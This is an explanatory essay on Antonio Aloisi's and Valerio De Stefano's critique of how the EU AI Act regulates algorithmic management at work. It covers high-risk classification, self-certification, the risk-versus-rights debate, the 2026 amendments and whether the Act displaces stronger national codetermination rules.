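# Antonio Aloisi's critique of how the EU AI Act regulates AI at work

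## Aloisi's work and what the AI Act requires of workplace systems

Antonio Aloisi, a labour lawyer in Madrid, argues that the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, protects workers poorly because it treats the software that hires, monitors and dismisses people as a product that its maker must ensure is safe before selling it. He and his frequent co-author Valerio De Stefano hold that safety checks and risk management are weak substitutes for rights that workers can enforce, and that the Act could displace stronger national rules. They also object that it leaves out collective bargaining, the usual way European workers get a say in how their workplace is run.

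Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as hiring, assigning tasks, monitoring, rating, rewarding and dismissing people. It is already common. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which more than 70% of managers said their company had some automated tool for giving staff instructions, monitoring them or evaluating their work. That figure includes any automated tool, though, and some workplace software is too simple to count as AI under the Act.

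Much of the critique addressed the draft AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, so some objections may not apply to the final law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a heavily revised text as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026.

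### Aloisi, De Stefano and their texts

Aloisi is a professor of European and comparative labour law at IE University Law School, according to his author page at Social Europe, an online policy magazine. He took his doctorate at Bocconi University in Milan in 2018 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence. In 2020 he won a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU research grant, for his project "Boss Ex Machina". Aloisi says the project aimed to map how automated decision-making works in practice and to assess whether EU and national law is adequate to deal with it. The project also gathered testimonies on how companies in manufacturing, logistics and services organise, monitor and recruit their workforces, according to IE University's *Antonio Aloisi, assistant professor at IE Law School*.

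Aloisi wrote *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022) with De Stefano, who teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. They argue that digital tools are more likely to take over managerial roles, and to intensify the way firms organise work, than to destroy jobs on a mass scale. This view explains a good deal of Aloisi's critique of the AI Act. If they are right, the laws that matter most for AI at work are those that limit what bosses may do. Europe already has many such limits, mostly in labour codes and collective agreements.

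The critique runs through several texts, not all of them joint work:

- April 2021: De Stefano alone, "The EU Proposed Regulation on AI: a threat to labour protection?", a blog post.
- 20 April 2021: Aloisi and De Stefano (2021), in *Introducing the algorithmic boss*, called the EU's rule-making process "promising" but added that collective bargaining would remain essential. The Commission published its draft the next day.
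- 2021: De Stefano and Aloisi, an article in Social Europe warning that the draft risked excluding the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) and falling short of data-protection requirements.
- 2023: Aloisi and De Stefano, "Between risk mitigation and labour rights enforcement", in the *European Labour Law Journal*.
- 2024: Aloisi alone, "Regulating algorithmic management at work in the European Union".
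- 2025: *From general to context specific data protection for workers* (2025), an article by Aloisi and others on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Which workplace systems are high-risk

The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter duties where legislators expect more harm. It bans a few practices outright, allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet set requirements, attaches transparency duties to some others (such as chatbots and deepfakes), and places few duties on the rest.

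The AI Act classes most software for hiring and managing people as high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that also includes education, credit scoring, policing and the courts. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of *Annex III*, point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for making decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, for monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour, and for allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The legislators' reason, given in *Recital 57* on the same site, is that such systems may appreciably affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights.

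Limb (b) refers to "work-related relationships" rather than employment contracts, so it can cover self-employed people. The European Commission's *Employment* page of examples includes a tutoring platform that suspends freelance teachers whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and a ride-hailing platform that adjusts each driver's pay by passenger ratings and completion times. Both are high-risk. The Commission adds that human oversight formally exists in the ride-hailing case, but appeals rarely change the outcome.

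The other feature is the phrase "intended to be used", which ties the classification to a system's purpose. A scheduler that ranks staff by punctuality, no-shows and customer ratings, and gives the best shifts to those ranked highest, is high-risk. A courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge to a wrong route also generates data about workers, but it is not high-risk, because its purpose is to keep deliveries running and any monitoring of the courier is incidental. If an employer used the parcel data to rate couriers, that would be a different use and the classification would have to change.

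Even a system within point 4 can escape. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives in full, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as booking interview slots or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register;
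- it improves the result of a human activity already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, as when a firm audits old hiring data for bias;
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

The boundaries between categories of task are unclear. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database. The Commission describes it as a narrow procedural task but then cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

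An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption cannot apply to it. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability, behaviour or location. This definition nearly describes the systems that limb (b) covers. A tool that scores identifiable workers will nearly always profile them, so the exemption should matter mainly for clerical tools used in hiring and much less for staff monitoring.

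The provider, roughly the company that makes the system, initially decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even if a manager signs off on the result, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance or how managers evaluate workers. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines, which were still a draft when Data Protection Report published the legal blog post *Is my use case a high risk AI system* in May 2026.

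### The ban on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban on emotion recognition at work covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and seems to leave out the inference of intentions. On that reading, a call centre may not use software that detects anger in an agent's voice, but the ban does not cover a tool that infers mood from the wording of an e-mail. The Act also does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so a camera that detects drowsiness in a lorry driver is lawful in principle. Emotion recognition systems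 that fall outside the ban are classed as high-risk.

### Who has to do what

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, and at work this is usually the employer. If a retailer licenses a CV-ranking tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

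An employer that builds an AI system for its own use can be both provider and deployer. An employer can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points to Article 25(1), which transfers those duties to a deployer in certain cases, including when it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants risks doing this.

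For a high-risk employment system the main duties are as follows.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trains and tests the system on data sets that meet quality criteria | Makes sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Risk | Runs a risk management system and a quality management system | Monitors the system in operation, and suspends use on signs of a risk to health, safety or rights |
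| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Writes the technical documentation and the instructions for use | Follows the instructions and keeps the system's logs for at least six months |
| Before the start | Assesses conformity with the requirements and registers the system | Informs the affected workers and their representatives |
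| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Informs the provider first, then the authorities |

Providers of employment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Outside bodies assess only certain products and, within Annex III, biometric systems.

The deployer's column comes mostly from the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which also says that deployers must inform people when they use a system to make or assist decisions about them. This covers job applicants as well as staff. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation, which the Austrian regulator RTR summarises in *Deployer obligations*. The right applies when a decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer what role the system played and what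 the main elements of the decision were.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties in that table do not yet apply to employers and software companies. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", proposed amendments. The legislators adopted a modified version on 8 July 2026. This final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

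The high-risk duties for Annex III systems, which include hiring and management software, now start on 2 December 2027. National Law Review reports the same date, and guides that still give August 2026 are out of date. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They did not postpone the right to an explanation, but it covers only high-risk systems, and they did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The right therefore probably applies to no system before December 2027.

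Some commentary describes only the Commission's proposal, which would have weakened the Act more than the final text does on two points. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a labour-law blog post, attacked the plan to replace the duty of providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff with encouragement by public authorities. The legislators kept a weaker duty on companies, which must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. The post also criticised the rule that lets providers judge their own systems not to be high-risk. That rule dates from 2024. The Commission proposed to end the registration of systems that providers exempt this way, but the final text keeps registration and requires less information.

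Other changes affect employers only marginally. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or union membership, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems, including hiring tools, whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities continue to supervise the employers who buy these systems. The legislators did not change point 4 of Annex III, the exemption in Article 6(3), the emotion-recognition ban or the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 2(11), which covers national rules more favourable to workers and appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is also unchanged.

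The delay could also leave more systems outside the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union has now clarified in a recital that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The rule covers "operators", a term that, as Taylor Wessing points out, includes deployers, so employers using these systems are exempt as well as providers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private employers have no such deadline. A CV-ranking tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could in principle stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Vendors update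 this kind of software frequently, however, so much will depend on which updates count as a significant change in design.

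## Why Aloisi finds product safety and risk management a poor fit for work

The AI Act takes its method from the EU's product-safety laws, which cover goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Legislators set general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer then declares that its product complies and puts it on sale, and public authorities mostly check afterwards. Aloisi and De Stefano object that this method lets companies selling workplace software judge for themselves whether it is safe for workers.

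The method also fits poorly with labour law. Yusifli (2024), in *The ‘Bouncing Ball’ Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that the Act mentions employers and workers but does not define them or link them to the supply-chain roles that carry its duties, such as provider and deployer.

### From the software company to the rejected applicant

Suppose a software company develops a tool that ranks CVs and licenses it to a supermarket chain, which interviews only the top twenty people on each list. The tool profiles applicants, so it is high-risk and no exemption applies.

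The software company must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An obvious risk is that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Article 9 (quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 9* page, as amended in July 2026) requires the company to eliminate or reduce such risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and control those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who judges this, but the company runs the risk management system, so in practice the company decides. It must also define metrics and thresholds before it tests the tool. It might decide, for example, that the tool passes if women reach the top twenty at least 90% as often as equally qualified men, and Article 9 does not settle whether 90% is enough.

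Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The chain's decision to interview only the top twenty applicants may affect applicants more than any flaw in the software, but it is largely outside the company's control. Applicants have no say at this stage, because Article 9 requires the company to consider whether the tool is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups but does not require it to consult anyone.

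Next the company writes the technical documentation and the instructions for use. The tool must be transparent enough for the chain to interpret its rankings. Peluso (2025), in *Diritti fondamentali, rischio, autoreferenzialità, obblighi datoriali (incerti) nell’AI Act*, an article on fundamental rights and employers' duties, finds this requirement vague because a provider might satisfy it by listing the factors behind a ranking without giving their weights. The chain would then know that gaps in employment affect the ranking, but not that a one-year gap lowers an applicant by forty places.

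The company may also follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes them as a way to make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. Under Article 40, a system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A standards committee could therefore in effect decide how large a gap a ranking tool may show between men and women. Trade unions can contribute to writing the standards. Peluso sees standards as a possible check on self-certification, but he is wary of them because the standards organisations may have conflicts of interest and the Act gives them only vague principles to work from.

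The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under this procedure, called "internal control", it checks its own quality management and documentation without an outside body. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, registers the tool and sells it.

The supermarket chain must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to fundamental rights. Peluso traces this threshold to a 2019 EU regulation on product surveillance, to which the AI Act refers. Under that regulation, a product "presents a risk" if it could cause harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" in normal use. So the chain also decides what risk is acceptable, and like the software company, it has a commercial interest in that decision.

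The rejected applicant becomes involved only at this stage. Once the chain has told her that it uses the tool, she can invoke the right to an explanation under Article 86. The condition about harm is fairly easy to meet, because she only has to consider that the rejection harmed her fundamental rights. But she has to ask the chain, which may know little more than the software company has told it, and Article 86 does not oblige the chain to reconsider.

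She can also complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85. Yusifli notes that anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can do this. If the authority has sufficient reason to believe that the tool presents a risk, it must evaluate the tool. If the tool does not comply, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. None of this would get her an interview, and she would have to sue for a remedy of her own, most likely under discrimination law. The explanation could help her in such a case, because EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

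### The objections of 2021

De Stefano criticised self-certification on the day the Commission published its draft. In *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), a post on Wolters Kluwer's labour-law blog, he found it disappointing that providers would assess their own employment systems when some other high-risk systems needed an outside assessor (a notified body). He thought this especially worrying at work, where employers already have extensive powers over people. He and Aloisi returned to the point that November in Social Europe, in *Artificial intelligence and workers’ rights* (2021). They called the draft's approach "laissez-faire" and likened the required documentation to the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

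The objection still applies to the adopted Act, because the legislators kept internal control for employment systems. But providers also assess their own systems in education, credit scoring and policing, so the legislators did not single out workers for weaker protection.

Outside assessors might not solve the problem. Peluso wishes the Act used them more widely, and considers fines an inadequate substitute because a company can weigh a fine against the profit from breaking the rules. But Gaudio warns in *Reconciling risk and workers’ rights* (*European Labour Law Journal*, 2026) that outside auditors also have a conflict of interest, since the companies they assess pay them.

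De Stefano's other, more basic early complaint was that the draft seemed to assume employers should be allowed to use any system that met its procedural requirements. Under labour law, the first question is often whether an employer may monitor people in a given way at all, and several member states ban or severely restrict technological surveillance of workers. An employer in one of those countries could buy a fully certified monitoring tool that national law forbids it to use.

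This complaint is weaker than the one about self-certification. Under Recital 63 of the adopted Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU law or under national law, and the 2021 draft had a similar recital. The legislators also banned emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's draft would have allowed. The rest of the complaint depends on whether stricter national laws still apply alongside the Act, because the recital's deference to them is of little use if the Act displaces them.

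De Stefano also worried about the people who oversee these systems. A version of the draft that leaked in early April 2021 would have enabled overseers to disregard a system's output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". He thought even this was too weak, because it included no explicit protection against disciplinary action and no mention of specialised training. The Commission's official draft then dropped the reference to negative consequences.

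A recruiter at the supermarket chain has nothing to explain if she interviews the top twenty applicants. If she picks the applicant ranked 180th, she is overruling an expensive tool that her managers chose, and she may be blamed if the new hire does badly.

The final Act partly answers this objection. Overseers must now have training and authority, and Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that an overseer can disregard or reverse an output. But neither rule protects a recruiter who does this from discipline. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through digital labour platforms, does include such protection. Its Article 10 bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining overseers for exercising their functions. A food-delivery platform therefore has to protect its overseers in a way that a supermarket does not, though nothing about overseeing an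 algorithm explains the difference.

### What "risk" leaves out

Aloisi and De Stefano developed these complaints into a broader argument in *Between risk mitigation and labour rights enforcement* (2023), which compares the EU's draft rules with measures in the United States and Canada. They question whether the risk-based approach is consistent with enforcing fundamental rights at work, such as privacy, dignity, equality and collective rights. They argue that the notion of risk is often ambiguous and that a "scalable, decentralised framework" is not appropriate for enforcing constitutional labour rights. They also warn that the rush to regulate could increase legal uncertainty and encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between legal regimes.

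A framework is scalable if duties grow or shrink with the estimated risk, and decentralised if the regulated companies do much of the estimating. This might matter for rights. Suppose tests find that the CV-ranking tool marks down 50 of every 1,000 women because they are women, and the software company reduces the number to 5. In risk management terms, this is a tenfold improvement, and the company might reasonably call the remaining risk acceptable. But under discrimination law, each of those five women still has a claim. Gaudio contrasts risks, which are matters of probability and degree, with rights, which are either violated or not.

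The Commission's 2021 draft did not define "risk". The adopted Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but some ambiguity remains. A system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no "significant" risk, a provider may leave "acceptable" risk in place, and an employer must act when risk exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable". The Act does not define any of these thresholds. Peluso adds that the GDPR separates the risk of violating a right from the risk of harm, while the AI Act's definition mentions only harm. The difference matters if, for example, a tool unlawfully infers that an applicant belongs to a trade union and she gets the job anyway. Someone has breached her rights, but it is hard to say what harm she has suffered.

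The contrast between risk and rights can be exaggerated, though. Since 1989 an EU directive on health and safety at work has required employers to assess risks, so labour lawyers have long experience of the technique. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also allows proportionate limits on many rights, and judges who apply it have to weigh competing interests much as a risk manager does. However, judges do this in public and have no financial stake in the result. For this reason, the decentralised part of the framework seems to me a more serious problem than the scalable part.

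The 2023 article also examined a draft that lacked several protections now in the Act. The Commission's 2021 text did not give individuals a right to complain to an authority or to receive an explanation, and it did not require fundamental rights impact assessments. In *Navigating the impact of AI systems in the workplace*, an early labour-law assessment of the final Act, Cristofolini (2024) concludes that the Act improves on the drafts but still contains ambiguities and loopholes.

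### Giving affected people a part in risk management

Aloisi's more recent work is more constructive. In *Law and AI in Hiring*, an *ILR Review* article he co-wrote, Rigotti, Potocka-Sionek and colleagues (2026) ask how far the Act's tiered approach can protect job applicants' fundamental rights. They argue that regulation works better when it connects risk management with the protection of rights. To make that connection, they would involve affected groups through technical standard-setting, fundamental rights impact assessments and codetermination, which gives worker representatives a right to agree to or block certain decisions. They argue that this can turn compliance from "a box-ticking exercise into meaningful accountability".

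This differs from the 2023 article, which called the framework inappropriate for enforcing labour rights. The difference may reflect the different co-authors or the draft becoming law as much as any change in Aloisi's own view.

The proposals address the points in the CV example where companies decide alone. If unions and equality organisations helped to write the standard for ranking tools, the software company would no longer choose its own threshold for the gap between men and women. Codetermination would give staff representatives a say before the supermarket chain switched the tool on. Codetermination helps applicants less directly, because staff representatives answer to existing employees, who may care more about monitoring software than about how the company sifts strangers' CVs.

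The Act already requires impact assessments, but few private employers have to make one. Article 27 requires the assessment, before first use, from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services. It also requires one from companies, such as banks and insurers, that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but only for those systems. A bank must therefore assess its credit-scoring software but not, on that ground, its CV-ranking tool. A city council that ranks job applicants by software has to make an assessment, and a private hospital probably does too if it provides a public service, but a supermarket chain does not.

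An organisation that does fall under Article 27 must identify which groups its system could harm and how, and say what it will do if the harm occurs. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority. But it carries out the assessment itself and doesn't have to involve workers or applicants, so Article 27 requires much less than Rigotti and colleagues want. Requiring more employers to do assessments would not be enough if they could still do them alone.

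### Two attempts to find rights in the risk-based rules

Gaudio accepts much of the diagnosis but thinks that interpretation can solve part of the problem. The GDPR and the AI Act tolerate some residual risk, but Gaudio argues that when an impact assessment concerns a right that labour law protects absolutely, the employer must eliminate the risk rather than just reduce it. For example, if a scheduling system might breach the rules on minimum rest, the employer would have to change the system or stop using it.

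For other rights, reducing the risk may be enough. Direct discrimination, such as marking down applicants because they are women, is unlawful outright, so on this reading an employer would have to remove any risk of it. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral criterion, such as an unbroken employment history, disadvantages one group. An employer may legally justify it with a legitimate aim and proportionate means, so Gaudio would accept measures that reduce the risk.

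Gaudio draws on the EU labour laws that already use risk assessment. Both the 1989 safety directive and the Platform Work Directive lean towards eliminating risks, and the AI Act allows national rules that are more favourable to workers. He infers that where a provision can be read in two ways, the reading that fits labour law should prevail. He also argues that an employer remains liable for a violation even if it assessed the risks carefully.

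I find this persuasive about what employers owe. It is less persuasive about providers, because Article 9 expressly allows "acceptable" residual risk, and still less so about enforcement, as Gaudio concedes. When employers certify their own assessments, the paperwork can make a system look legitimate, and workers may need extra evidence to overcome that impression. Gaudio thinks this should be addressed through new policy, such as wider transparency duties and mandatory union participation. In practice, a rejected applicant might also never learn that the supermarket chain had found a risk and left it in place. The chain owes no assessment under Article 27, and although it may well owe one under the GDPR, that law does not require it to publish the result.

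Peluso starts from the employer's duty to monitor. On his reading, the conformity assessment allows a company to sell a system but settles nothing about the harm the system later does. A supermarket chain could not defend itself by saying that the tool was certified and that the chain followed the instructions. Article 26(5) obliges the chain to monitor for unacceptable risks to fundamental rights and to suspend the tool if it finds one. If the chain fails to act, it may be liable for the resulting damage. Peluso concludes that the Act, read as a whole, protects rights and does not require workers to accept any harm that remains after certification.

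This addresses De Stefano's worry about compliant systems better than a recital does, because it gives the employer a continuing duty. But the test is still whether a risk is "reasonable and acceptable", and Peluso admits that the employer judges this first, without any criteria. He contrasts this with Italian law on adjustments for disabled workers, which lets the person affected take part in the decision. The AI Act gives a rejected applicant no comparable role and no right to demand that the chain suspend its tool.

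Peluso suggests agreed procedures to guide employers, and expects that without them the courts will have to set the limits. Courts can do that only if someone sues. But bias in a ranking tool usually shows up only across hundreds of applications, which a single applicant, unlike the chain, cannot examine.

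## Whether the Act overrides stronger national workplace rules

A works council or trade union can examine how a system treats a whole workforce, which a single rejected applicant cannot do. Several EU states require employers to inform such bodies, or to reach agreement with them, before introducing software that monitors staff. In 2021 De Stefano and Aloisi warned that the AI Act might override those rules by preventing national law from protecting workers more than the Act does. The draft left that risk open, but legislators later added a clause that removes most of it.

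### The German, Italian and Spanish rules

Germany has the strongest of the three rules. Under section 87(1)(6) of its Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to monitor" as "capable of monitoring", whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers a lot of ordinary office software that logs who did what and when.

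This right is called codetermination. If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee with equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The committee decides by majority, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. A works council can therefore stop an employer from acting alone, but it can't keep a system out permanently if the committee disagrees. The right doesn't apply where a statute or a collective agreement already settles the matter, and no one can exercise it in the many smaller companies that have no works council.

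In Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 covers equipment that can monitor workers remotely. An employer may install it only for organisational or production needs, for safety or to protect company property. The employer must first get the agreement of the union representatives or, failing that, the permission of the labour inspectorate. Since a reform in 2015, employers have needed neither for attendance recorders or the tools workers use to do their jobs, and whether that exemption covers monitoring software on a work laptop can be disputed. Even so, Ingrao and Marinelli, in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, a commentary on Italy's 2025 AI law, find that the Statute still restrains the indiscriminate collection of workers' data.

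Spain's rule only requires employers to share information. Article 64.4(d) of its Workers' Statute, added in 2021, entitles the works council to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions or getting and keeping a job. A Spanish supermarket chain would have to tell its works council what its CV-ranking tool takes into account, but the council could not block the tool.

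### How a market law could displace them

In April 2021, De Stefano warned in a Wolters Kluwer post of a "deregulating landslide" in European labour law. That November, he and Aloisi set out the legal reasoning behind this warning in Social Europe.

The argument starts from the draft's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works better. An EU regulation prevails over any national law that conflicts with it. Where the EU has fully harmonised a subject, member states generally may not add stricter rules of their own, an effect lawyers call pre-emption.

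The draft's first recital pointed towards full harmonisation. In the text printed beside the European Parliament's (2024) amendments, the regulation lets AI products and services move freely across borders, so member states may not restrict how companies develop, sell or use AI systems unless the regulation explicitly allows it. A duty to get the works council's agreement restricts how companies use AI. De Stefano and Aloisi expected companies to attack such duties as an obstacle to trade in AI services and as disproportionate, given the safeguards already in the draft.

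That was plausible. In 2009 the EU Court of Justice treated Italy's ban on motorcycles towing trailers as an obstacle to trade, because few people would buy a trailer they were not allowed to use. Italy kept its ban only because the Court accepted that road safety justified it.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the draft and the national rules cover the same ground. The draft set requirements for monitoring systems and their operation, while codetermination settles who decides whether a workplace will have one. Under Article 29(2) of the draft, the employer's duty to follow the provider's instructions did not affect its other duties under national law. Article 114(2) of the Treaty also excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons" from this kind of harmonisation, a point that the Social Europe article does not discuss. In 2021 it was therefore possible, but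 probably not the most likely outcome, that the Act would limit national protections. Still, it would have taken a court case to settle the question, and until then every employer with a certified product could have used the possibility of an override as a threat in negotiations.

### The argument from data protection

De Stefano and Aloisi also argued that displacing national rules on employees' data would contradict the Commission's assurance that its proposal was without prejudice to the GDPR. Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to adopt more specific rules on such data, by law or by collective agreement, for purposes that include recruitment, the organisation of work and dismissal. If the AI Act displaced those rules, it would take away something the GDPR expressly permits.

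They added that national data protection authorities treat compliance with domestic monitoring rules as a condition of lawful processing. On that view, an Italian employer that ignores Article 4 of the Workers' Statute also breaches the GDPR.

This argument is better than the first for most of the software at issue, since a system that scores identifiable workers must process their personal data. But it doesn't cover every system, because one that sets staffing levels from sales forecasts may use no personal data, and the authors themselves pointed out that the risks of such tools go well beyond privacy.

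The Court of Justice has since clarified the limits of Article 88. In 2023 it held, in a case about teachers in the German state of Hesse, that a national rule does not qualify if it merely repeats the GDPR without adding specific safeguards. In December 2024 it ruled on a German works agreement that let a company transfer staff data to test the personnel software Workday. It held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general requirements and that judges may review them in full. Employers and works councils can therefore use Article 88 to add to the GDPR's protections but not to weaken them. Article 88 also does not require any state to act. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, has called for a new EU instrument to make the article enforceable.

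### From request to clause

In November 2021 De Stefano and Aloisi asked for an explicit provision that the regulation was without prejudice to "any existing or future labour and employment protection" concerning the introduction and use of AI tools at work. A similar proposal reached the European Parliament seven months later. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*, which records a Portuguese Socialist member's work on the Act, includes a proposed article under which the regulation would not affect national labour law or collective agreements. States could impose "more stringent obligations" than those in the regulation to protect workers against employers' use of AI. A companion recital, which Parltrack dates to 13 June 2022, cited Article 114(2). The recital also appears in Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*,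 so it had more than one sponsor.

The full Parliament adopted a reworded version on 14 June 2023, which became Article 2(11) of the final Act almost unchanged. It allows the EU and the member states to keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers in terms of protecting their rights" where employers use AI systems. They may also encourage or permit collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

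The final Act changed some of the 2022 wording. The general statement that the regulation does not affect national labour law moved from the articles to a recital, which can guide interpretation but cannot override an article. In the final recital 9, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the protected national law must also be "in compliance with Union law". The final wording drops the reference to Article 114(2) and the mention of information, consultation and participation as part of the labour law that the Act does not affect. The last omission matters less because recital 92 separately preserves employers' existing duties to inform and consult.

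Aloisi and De Stefano had asked for such a clause shortly before, but this is only weak evidence that they influenced it, because trade unions wanted the same thing. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, credited "progressive forces in the European Parliament" for the clause. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, also welcomed it.

Labour lawyers who have written about the final text mostly treat it as a floor. Cristofolini calls the Act a minimum shared framework that leaves room for better national rules and agreements. Biasi, in *Le implicazioni dell'IA sul lavoro*, lecture slides from November 2025, reads Article 2(11) and recital 9 together as allowing whichever rule favours workers more to apply.

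### A German works council refuses

Suppose a warehouse company in Germany buys software that scores each order picker on speed and errors. The provider has self-assessed the software and attached the CE marking. The works council refuses to agree to the software because it expects managers to use low scores to get rid of older workers.

Under the 2021 draft, the company could have argued that the EU had already set the conditions for such software and that this product met them. Recital 1 ruled out further restrictions on use unless the regulation authorised them, and nothing in the draft authorised codetermination. The company could also have argued that section 87 does not apply where legislation already settles the matter, and that an EU regulation is legislation.

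The works council would have replied that, under recital 41 of the draft, classifying a system as high-risk did not make its use lawful under national law. But recital 41 referred to national law "compatible with Union law", and the two sides disputed whether section 87 was compatible. The works council would have had to rely instead on Article 29(2), Article 114(2) and the GDPR. A German court would probably have sided with the works council. It might also have referred the question to the Court of Justice, which usually takes more than a year to answer.

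Under the final Act, the company's argument fails. Recital 1 still rules out national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly authorise, but Article 2(11) now authorises member states to maintain laws that protect workers when their employer uses AI. Section 87 is such a law, and Germany is maintaining it. The CE marking entitles the provider to sell the software, but the company still needs an agreement before it can switch the software on.

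The works council can then take the dispute to the conciliation committee. It can bring an expert at the company's expense, because since 2021 German law has treated outside expertise as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI. The committee might allow the software on condition that managers see only team averages and that nobody uses the scores in a dismissal. The works council may well not get the outright refusal it wanted, but that outcome would result from German law, not the AI Act.

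### Who counts as a worker, and what counts as use

Other cases are less clear, partly because Article 2(11) refers to "workers" and "employers" and the Act defines neither. The high-risk category is wider than those words suggest and includes recruitment and some self-employed work, an extension that De Stefano welcomed in April 2021. The Act may therefore regulate software used on people whom Article 2(11) does not protect.

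A translation agency might use software to rank its freelancers and stop offering work to those at the bottom, and a member state might want to require a human to make that decision. If the agency counts as a digital labour platform, the Platform Work Directive applies, and recital 9 says the Act does not affect that directive. Otherwise, the state would have to argue that genuinely self-employed translators are "workers", which in EU law usually means people who work for pay under someone else's direction. In *El impacto laboral del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial*, Mercader Uguina and Velasco Pardo (2025) derive from Article 2(11) and recital 9 a principle that the Act must not impair the rights of *trabajadores por cuenta ajena*, or employees. That reading would exclude the translators.

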